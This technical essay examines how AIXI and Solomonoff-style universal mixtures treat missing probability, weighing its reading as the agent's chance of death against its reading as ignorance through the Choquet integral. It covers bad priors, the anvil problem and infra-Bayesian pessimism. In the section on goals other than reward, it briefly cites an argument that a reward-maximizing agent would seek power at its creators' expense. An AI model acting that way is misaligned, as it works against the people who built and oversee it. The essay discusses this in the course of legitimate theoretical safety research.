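The bound holds because the ratio is at most 1/w. The probability of a string is a product of next-symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* uses this to split the total into expected relative entropies, one for each step.

Each step's contribution splits again into a prediction term and a loss term. Let λ be the conditional loss at x. Then ξ(a | x) = (1 − λ)·ξ_norm(a | x), and therefore

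ln(μ(a | x)/ξ(a | x)) = ln(μ(a | x)/ξ_norm(a | x)) + ln(1/(1 − λ)).

The first term measures how far the normalized predictions are from the true ones, and the second depends only on the missing probability. Each has an expected value of at least 0, and these expected values add up to at most ln(1/w) over all steps. Since λ is at most ln(1/(1 − λ)), the expected sum of the conditional losses is also at most ln(1/w). With w = 2^(−K(μ)), this bound is K(μ) ln 2, which has the same form as Solomonoff's bound.

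A single bound limits the sum of the two terms, so any loss lowers the limit on prediction errors. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that relative entropy also bounds the sum of squared errors, so the limit applies to Solomonoff's original measure of error too.

The bound can be nearly exact. If the safe environment in the equal-weights example is the true one and only one percept is possible, there are no prediction errors, and the loss terms add up to exactly ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The agent's estimated chances of death, 5% at first and less at each later step, add up to about 0.68.

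In a safe 100-bit environment, the expected total is at most about 69, so the estimate exceeds 10% on at most 693 steps on average. A much larger total is also unlikely. Hutter and Muchnik prove that the total prediction error, measured by Hellinger distance, exceeds ln(1/w) + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). A similar argument works for the loss. The product of all the factors 1/(1 − λ) is at most (1/w)·ξ_norm(x)/μ(x), and the expected value of ξ_norm(x)/μ(x) is at most 1, so the total loss exceeds ln(1/w) + c with probability at most e^(−c). In the 100-bit environment, the chance of a total above 77 is less than 1 in 1,000.

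A total of 69 would still be a lot of false alarms. In a risky environment, the true risks of death that an agent lives to face add up, on average, to its probability of ever dying, which is at most 1.

The bound also doesn't limit when the losses occur, as Hutter points out for prediction errors in general. According to the abstract of the 2016 paper, the agent's belief that it will survive "increases over time", but it doesn't increase at every step. If an environment becomes dangerous only at step 100, an agent that gives that environment some weight estimates a higher chance of death at step 100 than at step 99.

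AIXI's estimate of its chance of death has to rise again and again, even in a safe environment. The estimates over all steps have a finite sum, so if the estimate only ever fell, it would eventually drop below 1/n at step n. But programs that stop after n steps keep it above a constant times 2^(−K(n)), and K(n) is small for some large n because they have short descriptions. At n = 2¹⁰⁰, for example, 1/n is about 10⁻³⁰, while 2^(−K(n)) is roughly 1 in 4,400, ignoring constants.

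### Actions the agent never tries

All of these results concern the actions that the agent actually takes. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff. At each step the agent can walk, which always returns a percept, or jump, which ends its percepts for certain. As long as it only walks, the environment with the deadly cliff and its normalized version predict exactly the same percepts, so their odds never change. (Normalization has nothing to rescale after a jump, so we have to choose some percept for the agent to receive there.)

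Suppose the agent gives these two environments equal weight, walking gives a reward of 0.6 at every step, and no reward is above 1. Jumping then has a value of at most ½ · 1 = 0.5, so the agent never jumps. After a million steps, it still gives jumping a 50% chance of killing it, because it could rule that out only by jumping and surviving. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal.

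AIXI's full mixture contains many other environments, so its estimate for jumping may change as their weights change, but the theorems don't guarantee that it converges to the truth. This matters because an agent has to compare actions, including ones it has never tried, and its estimates for untried actions can depend on the prior indefinitely.

### How the prior sets the loss

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a lemma that makes it easy to change the prior. If we mix a universal mixture ξ with any other lower semicomputable environment, the result is again a universal mixture, provided that ξ keeps some positive share. Let D be an environment that never produces a percept and S one that always does. Consider

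ξ′ = 0.001·ξ + s·D + (0.999 − s)·S.

D loses all its probability at the first step and S loses none, so the initial loss of ξ′ is between s and s + 0.001. We can bring the initial loss as close as we like to any number between 0 and 1 by choosing s and, if necessary, giving ξ a smaller share. It can't be exactly 0 or 1, because every universal mixture includes both D and S.

This barely affects prediction. The weight of every environment falls by at most a factor of 1,000, which adds at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the bound on total prediction loss, and the first percept rules out D. But an agent must choose its first action before that percept arrives, and we can also make the loss of probability depend on an action instead of a time.

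Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* works similarly. For any computable policy π, it gives a large weight to an environment that behaves like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. AIXI then follows π for as long as it expects more than a small reward ε from doing so. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses this prior as an example of how AIXI can fail to learn to act optimally.

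We can replace the zero rewards with silence, since the recursive value is the same for both. While the agent follows π, the punishing environment makes exactly the same predictions as ξ, so its weight stays at 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent's conditional loss for any other action is at least 99%. If we read that loss as the chance of death, this AIXI is at least 99% sure that it will die if it departs from π, which could be any habit. No percept it receives while following π changes that. It deviates only if it expects almost no reward from following π.

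Another of their constructions, the *indifference prior*, removes the connection between actions and loss for the first m steps. It comes from a universal machine that scrambles the agent's actions with a random key before any program reads them, so the probabilities of the percepts and the conditional loss are the same for all actions. If m is a million, an AIXI with this prior gives walking and jumping the same chance of death for a million steps, whatever it observes. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because all its programs are longer than m bits. The convergence theorem still applies, but when m is a million, its bound on the total loss is about 690,000.

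Changing the universal machine changes the standard bounds for Kolmogorov complexity and sequence prediction by only a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's behaviour has no such guarantee.

### Evidence for a death probability

A personal probability can depend on a prior, so the results about bad priors don't rule out the death reading. The estimate also behaves in some ways as a belief about death should. It falls by the amount Bayes' rule requires when the agent survives a risk, and it can stay high for a dangerous action the agent has never tried.

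But the decline of the loss is not evidence that it measures the chance of death, because the loss would decline in the same way if it had nothing to do with death. The derivation of the bound uses only the weight of μ and the fact that μ loses no probability. A program that stops loses its weight when the next percept arrives, even if stopping means only that it has run out of predictions.

It is also hard for evidence to raise the estimate reliably. If AIXI sees many machines break after a fall, this may favour environments in which its own percepts would stop too, but it equally favours the normalized versions of those environments, in which the same machines break and AIXI's percepts continue. No observation can raise the odds of a risky environment against its normalized version above their prior odds. If μ is computable, a short program can turn μ into μ_norm, so μ_norm has at least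 a fixed fraction of μ's prior weight. That fraction depends on the universal machine.

An agent that represents death as a trap has the same difficulty, because it never receives the death percept while it is alive. The difficulty applies to learning about one's own death in general, so it doesn't favour another interpretation of the missing probability. Because of this difficulty, a conditional loss of 10% for some action may reflect the choice of universal machine more than the action's danger, even after long experience.

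## Objections to equating the end of a program with the end of an agent

A conditional loss that depends on the universal machine could still be a crude estimate of the chance of death. Some critics doubt even this, because they think a program that stops producing output is a poor way to represent an agent's destruction.

### Whether AIXI can foresee its own destruction

The debate is older than the 2016 paper. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argued that AIXI cannot form the hypothesis that it will die. AIXI treats the world as a separate machine that sends it percepts, and its equation assumes that it will go on choosing actions by the same rule whatever happens to its body. But any approximation of AIXI that someone builds is a physical object, which an anvil can smash. Bensinger thinks such an agent might drop the anvil on itself. It might expect to go on seeing the laboratory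 afterwards, or, if its lens tends to get gritty, to see better without the lens.

The post is a dialogue in which Bensinger's fictional opponent suggests two remedies that resemble the later death proposal. One is a special death symbol that can be followed only by itself, and the other is to add programs that halt. Bensinger replies that the agent would have no reason to believe in either kind of ending because, whatever it has seen so far, some program that prints those percepts and then more like them is shorter than one that prints them and then ends. He compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting hurt while making toast, and asks what probability that person should give to the next attempt ending the universe.

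The 2016 proposal answers part of this objection. AIXI's mixture already contains programs that stop producing output. Cole Wyeth, who later developed the ignorance reading with Hutter, points this out in a comment on Bensinger's post and adds that such a program can sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. Martin and colleagues also showed that AIXI acts as if the end of output were a permanent state with zero reward. AIXI can therefore assign some probability to its percepts ending and take that into account when it chooses actions.

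Bensinger's argument about program length is too strong in general, because the 2011 construction for selected bits produces a string z of ordinary 0s and 1s after which nearly all the probability is missing. But he is largely right about the anvil, because no observation can raise the probability of an environment where the blow ends the percepts relative to a version of it where they continue.

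Two of Bensinger's complaints remain. The first is about damage that doesn't kill the agent. If a blow scrambles the robot's memory, or a technician replaces its program, percepts keep arriving and no probability is missing, but AIXI still plans as if its present policy will choose every later action. The second is about the world after the agent is gone. Bensinger tells a reader that a halting program predicts the end of everything, including AIXI, rather than a world that continues without AIXI. This distinction doesn't matter for an agent that only adds up its own rewards, but it does for a bomb-disposal robot that ought to sacrifice itself for a crowd, because a program that has stopped producing percepts can't show whether the crowd survives.

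Wyeth reports that Hutter expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice. An agent can watch its own body through its camera and learn how it works, except perhaps for the part that stores and produces its actions. Another reader of the post suggests this might succeed if an AIXI agent runs on several machines that are in different places and share their data. Whenever one machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act in that place, so it could learn to protect the others. But it would learn this from blank readings, which are also percepts, and would never observe its percepts end.

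### Silence without destruction

In 2025 Wyeth objected that missing probability does not measure the chance of death, because AIXI's model may predict that percepts will end when nothing threatens the agent, and may also predict that the agent will be destroyed while percepts continue.

The first failure arises because AIXI's mixture contains many kinds of programs that stop. For every program, it includes copies that stop after a given number of steps, and the same construction works for any stopping rule. Take a computable test that takes k bits to write, such as "the camera has sent 2²⁰ frames". For every program p, another program about k bits longer runs p until the history passes the test, then stops printing. At that moment the conditional loss is at least a constant times 2^(−k), whatever the test is about. An ending is therefore likely at histories that are easy to describe.

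Wyeth grants that an agent may be destroyed at some of these moments. Destruction can happen only once, which makes it relatively easy to pick out. But many other simple descriptions pick out moments that have nothing to do with destruction. Suppose a rule for recognizing a fatal blow takes 40 bits and the rule about 2²⁰ frames takes 10. Programs that stop by the second rule then have about a billion times the weight of those that stop by the first. Experience doesn't correct this, because a program with either rule makes the same predictions as the original program until its stopping condition is met.

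A defender of the death reading can reply that many of these false alarms are harmless. The rule about frames removes the same share of probability whatever the agent does next, so it scales the values of all actions equally and doesn't change which is best. But rules can also depend on the agent's actions. A program might stop when the robot turns left for the hundredth time, and this rule is about as short as the one about frames. After 99 left turns, the program makes one more left turn look dangerous.

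### Destruction without silence

A robot in a factory with a hydraulic press illustrates the second failure. At each step the robot receives a camera frame and a reward. Two programs of similar length simulate the factory, and both have fitted every frame so far. In both simulations, the press crushes the robot and its camera if the robot steps inside. After that, one program prints black frames with a reward of 0 forever, whatever the robot does, and the other prints nothing.

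The two programs agree that the press destroys the robot, but only the second loses probability. Wyeth expects AIXI to predict something like the first, where its actions have no effect once its motors are gone. This might even be the right way for it to foresee death. He pictures his own death similarly, either as blackness or as watching events he can no longer influence.

It isn't obvious which program should be shorter. One reader of Bensinger's post expects programs that continue after the blow to be longer, since they have to treat the agent's computer as a special part of the world. Another replies that every program has to single out that part anyway, because the percepts arrive there. In the factory, both programs need a routine that looks up the camera's signal in the simulation. If there is no signal, the routine can report black or keep waiting, and either choice takes few bits.

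A few bits of program length are enough to greatly change the conditional loss. Suppose the mixture contains only these two programs and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Staying outside the press gives a reward of 0.4 at every step, and the discount factors sum to 1.

| Length of the silent program, compared with the other | Conditional loss for stepping inside | Value of stepping inside | Value after subtracting 1 from every reward |
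|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits longer | 11% | 0 | −0.89 |
| Equal | 50% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 bits shorter | 89% | 0 | −0.11 |

All three agents are certain that the press will destroy the robot. If missing probability measures the chance of death, however, their estimates of that chance range from 11% to 89%. With the original rewards, all three stay outside despite this difference, because black frames and silence are both worth 0. After the subtraction, staying outside is worth −0.6, and the first agent still stays outside while the other two step into the press.

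More experience could make the loss even less informative. If the press crushes only the camera, the computer receives black frames, which refute the silent program. After several such accidents, the agent favours programs that print black frames when equipment breaks. Its conditional loss may then fall even for a blow that would also destroy the computer, although the agent has only learned more about what such blows do.

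Martin and colleagues partly answer this objection by also counting a permanent state with an unchanging percept as death. A defender could therefore add the probability of endless black frames to the conditional loss. In the factory example, the total is correctly 100% for all three agents. But the missing probability is then only part of the estimated chance of death, and the size of that part depends on details of the code. Adding the black frames also doesn't remove the false alarms from programs that stop for unrelated reasons.

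### An explicit symbol for the end

Sterkenburg doubts that semimeasures need an interpretation, because theorists adopted them for a formal reason, to get a class with universal elements. This alone doesn't refute the death reading, since mathematicians adopted complex numbers to solve cubic equations and engineers later found that they describe alternating currents well. But it does mean that the death reading needs independent support.

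His other objection is that the sequence itself could encode its end. The symbol ⊥, meaning "nothing more comes", can do this in two ways, which give very different results.

One way is to start again with a universal mixture over the symbols 0, 1 and ⊥, where every machine that prints ⊥ must repeat it forever. Like the three-symbol mixture for Campbell's tape, this one can predict endings but is still missing some probability, because its programs can stop printing before the first ⊥. Someone who counts it as death when a program stops printing then has two kinds of death in the same model, and adding a second end symbol would not fix this.

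The probability of ⊥ can also be far smaller than the missing probability. Any program that prints x and then ⊥ has a slightly longer counterpart that prints x and then 0. The probability of ⊥ after x is therefore at most a constant times the probability of a 0. In the 2011 construction with n = 100, z had a probability of at least about 2^(−14), and z0 had a probability of at most 2^(−100). Ignoring constants, the chance of ⊥ after z is therefore at most 2^(−86), or about 1 in 10²⁶, although nearly all the probability after z is missing.

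To print ⊥, the short program behind z would have to determine that its search for another estimate above the threshold will never succeed. A defender of the death reading could therefore reply to Sterkenburg that an encoded ending requires the program to print a symbol, but a world can end without one. However, this program is a poor example of a world ending, because it is still searching for its next symbol.

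The other way is to keep the original mixture ξ and assign its loss to ⊥, so that the probability of x followed by ⊥ is L(x). Martin and colleagues do the same with their death percept. If ξ is 1 on the empty string, the result is a proper measure, but by the earlier diagonal argument it is no longer lower semicomputable. Estimating the probability of ⊥ from below would require confirming that certain programs will never print again.

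Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, published in October, studies how errors in an agent's learned model affect its decisions. The paper warns that a permanent termination percept changes the formal environment, so that one has to check the assumptions about mixtures and domination again. For the converted ξ, we can carry out these checks:

- *Mixture.* Losses add up with the same weights as probabilities. Converting the mixture therefore gives the same result as converting each component and then mixing.
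- *Domination.* Let ρ be any lower semicomputable semimeasure over the three symbols in which only ⊥ follows ⊥. If we delete ⊥ from its outputs, we get a component of ξ whose loss after x is at least ρ's probability of x followed by ⊥. The converted ξ therefore dominates ρ.
- *Membership.* The converted ξ isn't lower semicomputable, so it doesn't belong to the class it dominates.

Suwandi avoids the issue by allowing only environments that return a percept after every action with probability 1. Then no probability is missing, but no algorithm can pick out exactly these environments.

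Sterkenburg's suggestion therefore doesn't eliminate the missing probability, unless we give up lower semicomputability, and it doesn't tell us what the remaining loss means.

### Three meanings of a silent program

The objections so far have involved three ideas of what happens when a program stops, all consistent with the same semimeasure. The world might end, the agent's input might end while the world continues, or the program might give no further predictions for percepts that keep arriving.

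The bomb-disposal robot's choice depends on what the end of a program means. If it means that the world ends, there is no crowd left to save. If it means that only the robot's input ends, the crowd may survive, and the robot's designer may want it to care about that. If it means that the program has run out of predictions, the robot should consult the programs that still make predictions.

An end of input isn't quite the same as death either. A cut cable would end an agent's percepts while its computer keeps running. Switching a robot off for ten years, on the other hand, need not lose any probability, because probability goes missing only if no percept ever comes. AIXI's time steps correspond to percepts rather than seconds, so the next percept is the first one after someone switches the robot on again.

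The best defence of the death reading treats each program as the actual process that generates the percepts. Sterkenburg, though critical of semimeasures, suggests that the most natural way to understand the assumption behind them is that a monotone machine with random input produces the data. Such a machine may at some point stop producing output, and Campbell argued that this is part of the hypothesis, just like the symbols the machine prints. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this view is coherent, since the true environment can give finite histories a positive probability.

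Taken literally, however, the program describes only the percepts. Wyeth argues that treating it as the whole world either reads too much into the mathematics or adds a commitment to solipsism, the view that nothing exists beyond one's own experience. A program may have an excellent model of the world and still calculate only what the agent is about to perceive, because calculating anything else would be wasted effort. When it stops producing output, the world it was modelling need not have ended. The literal view therefore supports the second meaning, an end of input. Equating that with death requires showing that the programs tend to stop producing output when something destroys the agent, and the example of the press suggests that this depends on how they handle a missing signal.

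### Programs that have not had time to print

Any approximation on a real computer has another source of missing probability. It can run each program for only a limited time, and some programs will not have printed their next symbol when the time runs out.

In the earlier example with three programs, the true conditional loss after 00 is 1/3, because B stops there while A prints another 0. Suppose that A needs 5,000 steps to produce its third 0. Someone who runs every program for 1,000 steps sees no program print a third symbol after 00, so the estimated loss is 100%. With 10,000 steps, the estimate falls to 1/3.

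An agent that read this gap as its chance of death would be sure it was about to die, only because A is slow. It would also tend to judge situations more dangerous when their outcomes take longer to calculate. For example, a chess-playing robot might rate a complicated position as more dangerous than an open lift shaft. More computing time reduces the part of the gap due to slow programs, but the agent can't in general tell, at any finite time, how much of the remaining gap comes from slow programs and how much from programs that will never print again.

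Martin and colleagues proposed their interpretation for an ideal agent and warned that computable agents may behave differently, so the example doesn't refute them. But it makes their interpretation hard to apply to any agent someone could build. Wyeth suggests treating both kinds of silent program as making no prediction. The agent then doesn't have to know whether a program will ever print again, because in either case it has no prediction from that program when it has to act.

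## Reading the missing probability as ignorance

If a program's stopping means only that it makes no further predictions, its share of the probability belongs to some continuation of the percepts, but the model doesn't determine which one. Normalization chooses one distribution over continuations. Wyeth and Hutter propose keeping every distribution compatible with the semimeasure, which means treating the semimeasure as an imprecise probability.

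### The core of a semimeasure

In the theory of imprecise probability, a *credal set* is a set of distributions that represents a state of belief. According to *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018), a set with one member is equivalent to an ordinary probability distribution, and the set of all distributions represents complete ignorance. A semimeasure falls between these extremes because it assigns some of the probability precisely and represents complete ignorance about the rest.

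The credal set that Wyeth and Hutter assign to a semimeasure ν is its *core*, which consists of all proper measures p with

p(S) ≥ ν(S) for every event S.

Here an event is a set of infinite sequences, so we define ν for sets as well as for strings. ν(S) is the probability, under the measure P over finite and infinite strings, that the output guarantees S. An output guarantees S if it is an infinite sequence in S or a finite string whose infinite continuations all lie in S.

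In the three-program example, A prints 000… with probability 1/2, B prints 00 and stops with probability 1/4, and C prints 0111… with probability 1/4. Every measure in the core gives at least 1/2 to the sequence 000…, at least 1/4 to 0111…, and at least 3/4 to the sequences that begin with 00. The last quarter must therefore go to sequences that begin with 00, but it can go to any of them. So the core contains exactly the measures

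p = ½ · A + ¼ · C + ¼ · q,

where q is any distribution over infinite sequences that begin with 00. After 00, the probability of a third 0 can be anything from 2/3 to 1.

A proper measure is in the core if and only if it gives every finite string at least the probability that ν does, since the inequality for strings implies the inequality for all other events. Solomonoff normalization never lowers the probability of a string, so the measure it produces is always in the core if ν is 1 on the empty string. The normalized measure mixture can be outside the core. In the example, it gives 00 a probability of only 2/3, but every measure in the core gives it at least 3/4.

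### The Choquet integral

An agent needs a single number for each policy, but different members of the core can give a policy different expected values. Wyeth and Hutter use an integral that Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a payoff f that is never negative, it is

∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db.

The formula cuts the payoff into thin horizontal slices and weights each slice by the probability of a payoff at least that high. For a proper measure, the weighted slices add up to the expected value.

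Suppose a ticket pays 3 if the third symbol is a 0 and 1 if it is a 1. The first unit of payoff is certain, so it counts in full. Only A guarantees the other two units, so they count with probability ½, and the Choquet integral is 1 + 2 · ½ = 2. For the distributions in the core, A contributes ½ · 3 to the expected payoff, C contributes ¼ · 1, and B contributes between ¼ · 1 and ¼ · 3, depending on q. The expected payoff therefore lies between 2 and 2.5, and the Choquet integral equals the minimum.

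In general, for bounded payoffs and semimeasures of this kind, the Choquet integral is the minimum expected value over the core, as Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1995. The definition of ν(S) shows why. A finite string counts toward ν(f ≥ b) only if all its continuations have a payoff of at least b, so it counts exactly when b is no more than the payoff of its worst continuation. The Choquet integral is therefore an ordinary expected value under P, with each finite string assigned the payoff of its worst continuation.

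Suppose the payoff is the discounted sum of rewards, and rewards can be 0 but never negative. The worst continuation of a history then has reward 0 at every later step, so an ended history is worth only the rewards it already contains. The recursive value counts ended histories the same way, so it equals the Choquet integral for every policy.

Someone who thinks the agent has died and someone who thinks the model has broken down will then rank all policies the same way, which limits what the ignorance reading can fix. If a robot avoids its hundredth left turn because some programs stop there, it will avoid the turn just as much when its designer reads the missing probability as ignorance.

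### The perilous environment under each reading

The two readings can give different results when 0 is not a possible reward, as in Wyeth and Hutter's perilous environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 ends the percepts with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward at step k has weight 2⁻ᵏ, so always taking action 1 has value 1 under every reading.

An agent that always takes action 2 receives its k-th reward only if it survives k coin flips, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Under the death reading, the value of this policy is

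Σ 2⁻ᵏ · 2⁻ᵏ · 2 = 2 · ⅓ = 2/3.

The iterative value is 0, because this policy has a constant chance of ending the percepts.

With the Choquet integral, the steps after an apparent ending also pay something. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 at every step. This adds

Σ 2⁻ᵏ · (1 − 2⁻ᵏ) · 1 = 1 − ⅓ = 2/3,

for a total of 4/3. Solomonoff normalization removes the risk of an ending altogether, so action 2 pays 2 at every step and the policy is worth 2.

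| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, recursive value | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Iterative value | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst continuation, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Worst continuation, 0 also possible | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Solomonoff normalization | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The pessimistic agent takes action 2, which looks deadly if the missing probability is read as the chance of death. The choice is reasonable on the agent's assumptions. If percepts always continue and every percept gives a reward of at least 1, action 2 can't do worse than action 1, so even an agent that assumes the worst should take it.

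In the fourth row, the designer adds 0 to the list of possible rewards, although the environment never gives that reward. The worst continuation now gives 0, so the value of action 2 falls to 2/3 and the agent switches to action 1, even though the environment hasn't changed. The recursive value doesn't depend on this list, because it counts only rewards with positive probability.

In return, the Choquet integral removes the sensitivity to shifted rewards that Martin and colleagues found. If the designer adds a constant to every possible reward, every infinite history gains the same amount, and so does the worst expected value of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds for payoffs that can be negative, because the full definition includes a second integral for them.

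The robot beside the hydraulic press illustrates this. After the designer subtracted 1 from every reward, two of the three agents stepped into the press under the death reading, because silence was then worth more than black frames. With the Choquet integral, the worst continuation of silence gives a reward of −1 at every step, as the black frames do. Stepping inside is worth −1 to all three agents and staying outside is worth −0.6, so all three stay outside, whatever weight the silent program has.

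Suwandi treats the choice between the readings as a substantive modelling decision that anyone extending the paper's results to semimeasures has to make first. The table shows why no extension could be neutral between the readings.

### Goals other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter came to this problem because they wanted to give AIXI goals other than reward. They cite an argument that, whatever rewards its creators choose, a reward-maximizing agent would seek power to secure them, even at its creators' expense. A utility function that the designer specifies directly may be preferable.

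Their general agent has a utility function u that assigns a non-negative number to every finite and infinite history. The value of a policy is the expected value of u under P, the measure for that policy and environment, and AIXI maximizes this value under its universal mixture. Someone who takes endings literally can freely choose the utility of each finite history. Someone who prefers the Choquet integral specifies utilities only for infinite histories, and each finite history gets the utility of its worst continuation.

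The pessimistic version of the ignorance reading is therefore mathematically a special case of the death reading, in which death is exactly as bad as the worst continuation of life. The death reading also covers cases that the ignorance reading cannot. A designer might want death to be worse than any continuation, as with a death reward of −3 when all other rewards are non-negative, or better than some continuations. No Choquet integral of the same utility function produces those values.

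For an optimal policy to exist, u must also be *continuous*, which roughly means that events far in the future make little difference. More exactly, for any infinite history, the utilities of all histories that share its first n steps must approach its utility as n grows. Discounted sums of bounded rewards satisfy this because the rewards after step n can change the total only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows.

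Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the utility function is discontinuous and no policy is optimal. An agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so pressing one step later is always better, but an agent that never presses gets 0. The utility function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent never presses, since histories that match it for a million steps can still have a utility near 1.

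With continuity, this can't happen. Take a sequence of policies whose values approach the best possible value. Because the agent has finitely many actions and percepts, some limiting policy matches infinitely many of them on any finite stretch of time. By continuity, its value is the limit of theirs.

### Computing the worst case

The Choquet integral has the clear technical advantage that an estimate of value made by running programs never falls. Someone running the programs can't know whether a silent one will print again. Under the Choquet integral, a program that has printed a history h so far is assigned the utility of h's worst continuation. If it prints another percept, some continuations drop out, and the worst of those left is at least as good as before.

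Wyeth and Hutter use this to prove that a policy's Choquet value is lower semicomputable if the utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and the semimeasure for the policy and environment is also lower semicomputable. The value of the best policy is then lower semicomputable too, because an algorithm can evaluate all policies in parallel and keep the highest estimate so far.

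Values under the death reading need not have this property. Suppose that rewards can be negative and program B, with weight 1/4, has printed two percepts. If B is finished, the agent receives nothing more. If B instead computes for a billion steps and then prints a percept with reward −1, the estimated value falls by a quarter of that percept's discount factor. When all rewards are zero or negative, the estimates only fall, which gives upper bounds and typically no lower ones. The property can also fail when utility is never negative. If u is 1 for the ended history 00 and 0 for all others, a policy's value is the semimeasure loss L(00), and its estimate drops whenever a program that seemed to have stopped after printing 00 prints again.

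The advantage disappears for AIXI's usual rewards, because both values are the same when rewards are non-negative and include 0. It also doesn't make AIXI itself easier to compute, because choosing an action requires comparing two values, and when both estimates are rising, one can overtake the other at any time. Leike and Hutter's limit-computable policy needs only limit-computable values, so lower semicomputable values don't directly improve their result. Dividing by the probability of the history so far often makes a value no longer lower semicomputable, but the agent can skip the division without changing the ranking of its options.

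Wyeth and Hutter do mention one use for lower semicomputable values. AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of its programs. It accepts a program's estimate of its own value only with a proof that the estimate is not too high. Lower semicomputable values can help to show that AIXItl approaches AIXI as these limits on length and time grow, depending on the strength of its proof system.

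### Ignorance without pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not inherently justify an agent in assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalization as an alternative.

*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the worst-case rule with two other rules for choosing with a set of distributions, E-admissibility and maximality. E-admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Maximality rules out an option only if some other option is better under every distribution in the set. In the perilous environment with 0 as a possible reward, always taking action 2 is worth anything from 2/3 to 2, depending on where the missing probability goes. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, so both rules permit either policy.

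The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. His rule, explained in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst cases. If the worst case has weight t, always taking action 2 is worth 2 − 4t/3, so the agent prefers it whenever t is below 3/4.

Wyeth has suggested a technical reason why a universal mixture might favour pessimism anyway. Suppose a program p fits a history x, and x has a short description. A slightly longer program runs p until x is complete and then always prints the percept with the worst prospects. For ordinary rewards, it prints the lowest reward forever. The mixture therefore gives a fair amount of probability to the worst continuation of any simple history, at least if an algorithm can compute the prospects and they don't depend on the agent's actions.

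A theorem about running times has a similar basis. If we draw an algorithm's inputs from the universal distribution, its average running time is of the same order as its worst-case running time, because the slowest input of each length has a short description.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. Running times can be enormous, so the slowest input can dominate the average even if its probability is small, but bounded rewards limit how much an unlikely continuation can change the value. If the program with the worst continuation is 10 bits longer than p, it has about 1/1,000 of p's weight, and with total rewards between 0 and 1, it can lower the value by only about 0.001. Wyeth also points out that the same construction works for the best continuation, so the mixture may act more like Hurwicz's rule. Both programs also keep making predictions, so their weight isn't missing, and their presence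 gives no reason to assign the weight of silent programs to the worst case.

A reader of Wyeth's post offers the milder argument that AIXI can't steer what it can't predict, so outcomes it is ignorant about will be about average, which is usually much worse than the outcomes it selects. This seems right, but it supports assigning the missing probability to an average continuation rather than the worst one.

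### Kosoy's case for the worst case

The most developed defence of pessimism comes from *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel in which each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy describes a sequence in which half of the bits follow a rule and the others may be incomputable. For example, every even-numbered bit might be 0. A Bayesian has to assign probabilities to the other bits too, using hypotheses simple enough to compute. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low complexity. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the even-numbered bits are 0, which leaves the other bits open.

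The agent has a prior over such sets and assumes the worst only within each of them. Kosoy therefore rejects the objection that a pessimist would plan for having a stroke in the next few seconds. A hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns it will use that limit when it plans. In her view, the agent assumes the worst only about what it can't learn, so it can count on any gain it expects.

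*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to the theory, illustrates the benefit with a bet. A powerful predictor, Omega, chooses one of two yes-or-no questions to ask. For each question, yes and no are equally likely to be right. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one costs $1. A Bayesian who ignores how Omega chooses expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can choose a question he will get wrong unless he would be right about both, which happens only a quarter of the time. He therefore loses with probability 3/4, and his true expected loss is 47.5 cents. A pessimist whose credal set includes every way Omega might choose will refuse to bet.

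Pessimism helps here because Omega chooses the question to hurt the bettor. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) likewise assumes that an adversary picks distributions from each set, and proves limits on how much the agent can lose. The agent plans for the worst case to get this guarantee, and doesn't have to believe that the worst case will happen. But in most environments, no adversary chooses what happens after a program goes silent, so the agent may give up a lot for a guarantee it rarely needs.

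Kosoy has replied to the charge of bias by reducing Hurwicz's rule to pure pessimism. Suppose an agent uses the rule with weight t on the worst case, and let q be the distribution in its set that is best for its chosen action. Replacing each distribution p in the set with the mixture tp + (1 − t)q gives a new set. The chosen action is also optimal for a pure pessimist with the new set, because any other action's worst case there is at most its Hurwicz value. If the utility function is simple and t is not too small, the new set is about as simple as the old one. A theory of pessimists therefore also covers agents that use Hurwicz's rule in this way, but the reduction doesn't determine which set or which t an agent should start with.

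Kosoy has also proposed judging decision rules by whether they allow learning, meaning that a patient agent eventually does almost as well as if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. For a natural class of hypotheses, the worst-case rule and Hurwicz's averages pass this test, while a rule that adds two worst-case values for different rewards generally fails. She left open whether any other interesting rule passes. If none does, that would be a new argument for using the worst case or a mixture with it.

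### From infra-Bayesian sets to the core

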